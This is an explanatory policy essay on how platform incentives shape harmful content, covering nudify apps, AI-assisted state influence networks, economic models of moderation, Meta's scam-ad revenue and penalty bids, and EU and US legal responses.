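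Cutting off payments could also reduce the supply of free pictures, because sites give them away to sell subscriptions and would have less reason to offer them if they couldn't collect money. Mantzarlis found that the sites rely on mainstream firms such as Cloudflare and Google. Shultz and colleagues want to impose legal duties of care on hosts, payment providers, app stores and domain registrars. The Commission began with the services through which people reach the apps, asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they do to keep the apps out.

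A ban on tools also has to distinguish nudify apps from general image software. Minnesota passed its own ban, and xAI has sued to block it. Masnick has no sympathy for the apps or for xAI's owner, Elon Musk, but thinks the law is clearly unconstitutional because it is so broad. The EU wording is narrower because it depends on consent and on whether the person is recognisable, but it leaves open how a general-purpose generator would check either.

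### State influence campaigns

Payout rules do little about state propaganda, because governments fund it to reach an audience rather than to earn revenue. Meta's March 2026 report describes several covert networks that the company took down. A Russian network targeted sub-Saharan Africa with AI-made posts presented as grassroots news. A network inside Pakistan used AI to choose targets, write in several languages and generate photorealistic video in support of the central government. An Iranian network addressed English speakers through invented experts, including fake political scientists, and used a second tier of accounts to spread their posts.

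A classifier that reads one post at a time has little evidence to use here. A fake political scientist who criticises American foreign policy breaks no content rule, and a real one could have written the same words. Detecting AI use doesn't show that a post is deceptive either, since honest newsrooms use AI to translate. The accounts offer better evidence, such as the shared infrastructure and upload times that Google's system used to find linked channels. Platforms can use this evidence without knowing the motive. The 31 hacked accounts that posted AI war clips on X were reportedly used to earn revenue, but a government could have run them in the same way, and the same signals would expose either operation.

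Removing a network early also wastes the time its operator spent building it. The Iranian campaign began in the summer of 2025, and Meta says it disrupted the network that autumn or winter, before the network had built a genuine audience. AI makes it easy to invent new personas, but each one still needs time to gain followers. The approach can flag legitimate groups by mistake, because a campaign group whose members all post on the same day also looks coordinated. Meta's reports cover only the networks it found, so they don't show how often the approach succeeds.

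### Reach as a reward for people who aren't paid

Advocates of incentives answer the objection about money by arguing that reach is also a reward. Iyer's remark that Facebook was paying people with attention applies to anyone who wants an audience. For the believer with the ten-cent post, who earns $10 and values the audience at $3, the model gives these results.

| What the platform does | Expected gain per post |
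|---|---|
| Nothing further | $9.48 |
| Stops paying | $1.88 |
| Cuts reach to a tenth, but still pays | $0.59 |
| Stops paying and cuts reach to a tenth | −$0.17 |

Cutting reach does more than ending pay, because it reduces both the money and the attention a poster gets. It also protects viewers even if people who post out of belief keep posting, since nine tenths of the audience no longer sees the posts. Ending pay alone does not reduce the audience.

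The reply works best for persuasion and belief. But to cut the reach of particular posts, a platform must first identify them, and it will make errors. A change to the ranking formula, such as Facebook's decision to give angry reactions no weight, avoids this step but affects every post. Propagandists can also manufacture reach. The second tier of the Iranian network existed to produce the engagement that a ranking system would reward, so a platform that ranks by engagement has to find such accounts before it can rely on its engagement data.

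The reply fails when the poster doesn't need strangers to watch. Someone who collects sexual images gets most of what they want without a feed, and so does a bully whose only intended viewer is the victim. Ranking doesn't affect a fake that circulates in a private class chat. The removal duty is also hard to use there because, as Indicator notes, victims often can't get into the private groups where such images circulate as disappearing messages.

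## What platforms themselves earn and what the law requires

Platforms set pay rates and ranking formulas, so most measures that would change a poster's rewards depend on whether platforms want to use them. One objection is that they don't, because they profit from the same rewards. The evidence for this comes from economists, who have worked out how much harmful content a platform would remove if it cared only about profit, and from internal Meta documents, which describe how the company weighed lost revenue against fraudulent advertising.

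### How much moderation pays

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, compare a platform that sells advertising with one that charges its users. Each user in the model writes posts of a certain extremeness, x, from 0 to 1. Posting is worth αx to the user, because people with extreme views care more about expressing them. Reading is worth v, minus a penalty for every post more extreme than the user's own. If the platform removes everything above a cut-off y, and everyone between x and y uses it, a user at x gets

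αx + v − (y² − x²)/2

Anyone with a negative total leaves. The table uses v = 0.25 and α = 0.2, from one of the paper's examples.

| | Removes posts above | Share of people who use the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Free platform, no moderation | Nothing | 47% |
| Advertising | 0.71 | 71% |
| Greatest total benefit to users | 0.61 | 61% |
| Subscription | 0.41 | 41% |

An advertising platform earns the same from every user, so it wants as many as possible. Removing the most extreme posts drives away their authors but brings in a larger number of milder users. The platform stops at 0.71 because the mildest user is then just willing to stay, and making that user happier would earn it nothing more. A subscription platform removes more because happier users will pay a higher fee.

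However, subscription platforms are less likely to moderate at all. A fee keeps out mild users, and the extreme users who remain are less bothered by extreme posts. Of the 103 social media sites the researchers examined, only two did no moderation, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Sites funded by advertising tended to have looser written policies.

Better technology doesn't necessarily lead to more removal. Once a classifier is fairly accurate, further improvement makes both kinds of platform relax their standards, because they can keep mild users without removing as much. If losing a post doesn't bother its author much, an advertising platform may even prefer an imperfect classifier to a free, perfect one. Mistakes let some extreme users keep posting, and advertisers pay as much for them as for anyone else. Willner's cheap and accurate classifiers could therefore leave a profit-seeking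 platform removing no more than before. The model also leaves out harm to people who don't use the platform, such as the subject of a deepfake, so it probably understates the gap between what is profitable and what is best for everyone.

Advertisers in that model pay the same whatever appears beside their ads. Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, assume instead that unsafe posts damage an advertiser's reputation. As an invented example, suppose a platform has 100 users, an advertiser values showing its ad at one cent per user, and unsafe posts do 30 cents of damage to its reputation. The advertiser will pay up to 70 cents. If stricter moderation cuts the damage to 10 cents, the advertiser will pay up to 80 cents if the change drives away 10 users, but only 60 cents if it drives away 30.

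In this model, an advertising platform may profit most by removing nothing, if users like unsafe posts enough and advertisers don't mind them much. It may also remove too much, if advertisers mind them a lot and users care little. Some obvious remedies backfire in the model. A tax on advertising revenue makes a platform moderate less, because it keeps less of the revenue that moderation brings in. Stronger competition also tends to loosen moderation, because each platform has more reason to keep its users.

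### What happened when users saw fewer toxic posts

Both models make assumptions about how users react, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) measured those reactions in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension, which hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. It hid about 7% of the posts, comments and replies that the group would have seen.

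People in that group spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer ads there and 6% fewer on Twitter. At 2022 advertising prices, the researchers put the two companies' loss at about $440 in total, or some 60 cents a participant. Toxic posts seem to hold attention partly by arousing curiosity. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But opening the comments doesn't mean people enjoyed the posts, and there were signs that they wanted more money to read hateful ones.

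People who saw less toxicity wrote less of it, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, although the extension never hid their own posts. Hiding posts is a downstream measure, but it also reduced how much toxic material people produced. The group spent 22% more time on other websites, mainly other social media, so a platform that acts alone loses some attention to its rivals. This is an argument for a rule that binds all platforms.

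The size of the loss is uncertain. The participants were heavy desktop users, most of whom came through Twitter ads, and the extension could only hide posts, whereas a platform would replace them with others. Such replacement may be why Facebook's researchers saw no fall in activity when the company stopped rewarding angry reactions. Advertisers might also pay more to appear beside less harmful posts, but there is little evidence of this. The price of a thousand ad views on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Elon Musk's takeover alarmed advertisers, and rose to $2.23 by 2024.

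### Meta's revenue from scam advertisements

Toxic posts earn a platform money indirectly, by holding attention, whereas fraudulent advertisers pay it directly. Anyone with a Facebook account can buy an ad, so advertising is open to much the same people as ordinary posting.

In November 2025, Reuters began publishing a series of reports, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, based on internal Meta documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

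Meta's systems had flagged many of the advertisers, but the company banned an advertiser automatically only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud. Under the cost rule set out earlier, that threshold makes sense if wrongly banning an advertiser is 19 times as bad as letting a scammer continue. Human enforcement was lenient too. A small advertiser could collect at least eight flags for financial fraud before Meta blocked it, and some large ones collected more than 500 strikes. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million.

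Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave a selective view. He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that the 0.15% was not a hard limit and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

Meta says it removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Neither number shows how many scam ads remained. The 92% is a share of the ads Meta removed, so it leaves out every scam that both Meta and its users missed. The 159 million counts ads, so it can't be compared with the 15 billion, which counts how often people saw them. Falling user reports are better evidence, but they depend on people's willingness to report. According to a 2023 document, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected an estimated 96% of valid reports about scam messages,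 which would discourage people from reporting.

The clearest evidence about motive comes from China, where Meta sells ads to businesses that target users abroad. Banned ads made up 19% of its revenue there until a special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. According to a document, Meta then asked the team to pause after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", meaning chief executive Mark Zuckerberg. By mid-2025 the share was back at 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere. Whoever made the decision, Meta stopped using some of the tools that had halved the share of banned ads.

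### Charging suspected scammers more

Meta applied a different sanction to advertisers it suspected of running scams but was less than 95% sure about. From 2024, it charged them higher prices, which it called "penalty bids", to win auctions for ad space. This is an incentive measure because it raises the cost of posting and lets the advertiser decide whether to continue, but it depends entirely on a classifier to identify who should pay more.

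In principle, Meta's surcharge on flagged advertisers follows the logic of using milder sanctions when the evidence is weaker. But scams can have very high profit margins. Suppose, with invented figures, that a scam ad takes $100 from its victims and the ad space normally costs $10. If the price rises to $30, the scammer still makes $70. An honest shop that Meta has flagged by mistake, and that earns $15 from the same space, goes from a $5 profit to a $15 loss. Like a flat pay cut, the surcharge drives out honest businesses first.

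A higher surcharge would help, but the usual economic formula sets it too low. Economists often recommend a charge equal to the expected harm. If the classifier puts the chance of fraud at 80%, the expected harm of this ad is $80. A scammer who pays that and the normal price still makes $10, because the scammer keeps everything the victims lose but pays only 80% of it. More generally, with P for the probability of fraud, T for the victims' loss and a for the normal price of the ad, the scammer's profit is

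(1 − P)·T − a

A charge set by this formula deters the scammer only if that is negative, and the weaker the evidence, the less likely that is.

The platform also keeps the surcharge. Suppose Meta suspects 100 ads of being scams, 80 of them are, and each advertiser pays $10 per ad. If Meta raises the price to $30, and all 20 honest advertisers and 20 of the scammers leave, its revenue from these ads rises from $1,000 to $1,800. If it removed all the ads, it would earn nothing from them. The platform therefore has little reason to improve its classifier until it is sure enough to ban the remaining 60. It could remove this conflict of interest by holding the surcharge in reserve, then using it to refund honest advertisers and compensate scam victims.

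Meta's results were better than those in this example. Stone said that tests in the months after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue, so the higher prices must have deterred some advertisers. According to the documents, the financial effect was mixed because higher prices made up for part of the lost sales.

But the surcharge could also take the place of a ban. Meta found in 2024 that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more and kept selling it ads, though Meta says it later cut ties. Reuters tried to visit the company's registered address and found that it did not exist.

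From early 2025, Meta also tried paying a lower commission to agencies selling its ads in China if they brought in too many scams. That May, staff found that 800 accounts had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, with most of that amount coming from accounts that had special protection from enforcement. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, another replied that "the revenue impact is too high".

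### When breaking the rules costs the platform more

Becker's model of the offender applies to platforms as well as to the people who post on them. In a November 2024 document, Meta estimated that the scam ads with the highest legal risk earned it $3.5 billion every six months. Elsewhere it expected fines of up to $1 billion. Even if a $1 billion fine were certain, Meta would be $6 billion ahead after tolerating the ads for a year. According to the same document, leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, though Stone denied that this was company policy.

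Taiwan threatened a much larger penalty. It required Meta to verify every advertiser's identity, with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied. In 2025 Taiwan fined it only about $590,000, for four violations.

Verifying who pays for an ad doesn't require a detector to judge its content, and makes it harder for a banned advertiser to return under another name. In Meta's tests in markets that required verification, scam ads fell immediately by as much as 29%. Taiwan's government reports a 96% fall in investment scam ads, but it also introduced its own AI scanner and a reporting portal, so the fall can't all be attributed to verification.

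Meta's systems then showed the blocked ads more often in other countries. Staff wrote that revenue was "redistributed/rerouted" and that the harm moved too. Verifying advertisers everywhere would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue, or $7.9 billion on 2024 figures. Meta estimated that possible European and British rules making it liable for users' losses would cost it up to $9.3 billion. On these estimates, such rules would make worldwide verification nearly pay for itself. Stone said verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside other tools.

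Regulators can also choose a test that is too easy to pass, because platforms adapt to it much as posters adapt to a classifier. Officials in Japan judged Meta by searching its public Ad Library for scams. Meta's staff worked out which keywords the officials used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads they found, until the searches turned up none for several days. Japan didn't make verification compulsory. Stone pointed out that deleting an ad from the library also removes it from the platform, so the effort did some good. But the officials' sample no longer represented the ads that Japanese users were seeing.

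### Laws about posts and laws about design

Most legal duties on platforms concern particular posts. The Take It Down Act, for example, sets a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images, and Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required platforms to remove unlawful content quickly. Madio and Quinn review research that found the German law made tweets on topics such as migration less hateful, and that crimes against refugees fell in the areas most exposed to its effects. Removal laws can therefore change what people post, even though they contain no rules about incentives.

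The EU's Digital Services Act has rules on illegal posts and on reporting error rates. Articles 34 and 35 also require the largest platforms to assess the risks that come from how their services are designed and used, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. Those steps can include changing recommendation or advertising systems. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

Under this duty, platforms have so far written mostly about other people's behaviour. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026) reviewed the risk reports that large platforms published in November 2025, looking only at elections and civic debate. The platforms blamed "bad actors" and seldom examined whether their ranking or payments to creators were a cause. They listed many countermeasures but gave no baseline figures, so outsiders cannot judge whether any of them worked. The review also criticised the EU's summary of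 the first reports, which deliberately set no standard for later ones.

TikTok Lite shows that the same duty can be effective against a specific reward. In April 2024 TikTok launched the app in France and Spain with a scheme that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers. On 22 April the European Commission opened proceedings on the grounds that TikTok hadn't assessed the risks beforehand, especially of addiction among children. TikTok suspended the scheme two days later. In August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to get around this by launching a replacement.

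The case took 105 days, and the Commission didn't have to prove that anyone had become addicted. But the scheme was new, separate from the main app and limited to two countries, so TikTok lost little by giving it up. It also rewarded viewers, not the people who made the videos. Changing how the main feed ranks posts would affect far more revenue, so TikTok would have much more reason to fight it.

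In the United States, pressure on platforms to change their design comes mainly through lawsuits. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs argue that the platform's own conduct caused the harm. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury accepted such an argument about Instagram and YouTube and found Meta and Google negligent. Meta then asked the judge to throw out the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *California County Suing Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

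Plaintiffs suing over scam ads make a similar argument about revenue. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta in December 2025, accusing it of charging fraudsters "extra for the right to advertise scams", The Next Web (2026) reports. Santa Clara County in California followed in May 2026, seeking restitution, damages and a court order against unfair practices. On 22 October Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta on these allegations, according to Washenko (2026).

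Meta disputes the Virgin Islands' claims. In September 2026 it asked a court to dismiss one of the scam-ad suits, arguing that its terms of service don't promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America has argued in court papers that Section 230 doesn't give Meta sweeping immunity, according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026).

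Plaintiffs are using the penalty bids as evidence against Meta. KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users* quotes one complaint: "The riskier the advertiser, the more money Meta makes." That is a fair criticism of a surcharge that the platform keeps. But if the argument succeeds, a platform may decide that it is legally safer not to estimate an advertiser's risk than to estimate it and impose anything milder than a ban. Courts could avoid that by objecting to the profit rather than to the graduated penalty.

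### Whether design rules restrict speech

Advocates of design rules say such rules are also easier to reconcile with free speech. The Kids Online Safety Act, an American bill, would have given platforms a general duty to act in children's best interests. In his interview with Hendrix, Iyer supported such a duty but warned that a vague one lets critics say the government is deciding what people may post. A vague duty is also open to abuse, for instance by officials who consider posts by gay or transgender people harmful to children. Iyer prefers specific requirements, which he compares to building codes. Builders must follow construction rules but aren't responsible for everything that happens in a building.

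American courts usually strike down laws that restrict speech because of its content, but they are more tolerant of laws that apply regardless of content. A limit on how many strangers an account may message, or a ban on autoplay, has a good chance of counting as content-neutral.

Ranking is harder to classify because any rule about it affects which posts people see, even one as simple as Facebook's change to angry reactions. A rule that feeds must favour "quality" would be worse, since somebody would have to define quality. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform that compiles a feed using its own content standards engages in expression protected by the First Amendment. The majority left open whether that covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A ranking formula based on predicted clicks might therefore get less protection than one that demotes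 falsehoods, although critics of platforms usually want the second.

Laws that restrict payment for speech can also violate the First Amendment. In 1991 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that took away criminals' income from books about their crimes, because it placed a financial burden on speech based on its content. A law that required platforms to stop paying for false war videos could fail for the same reason as a law that required them to delete the videos. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so platforms can choose to stop paying for these videos without violating it.
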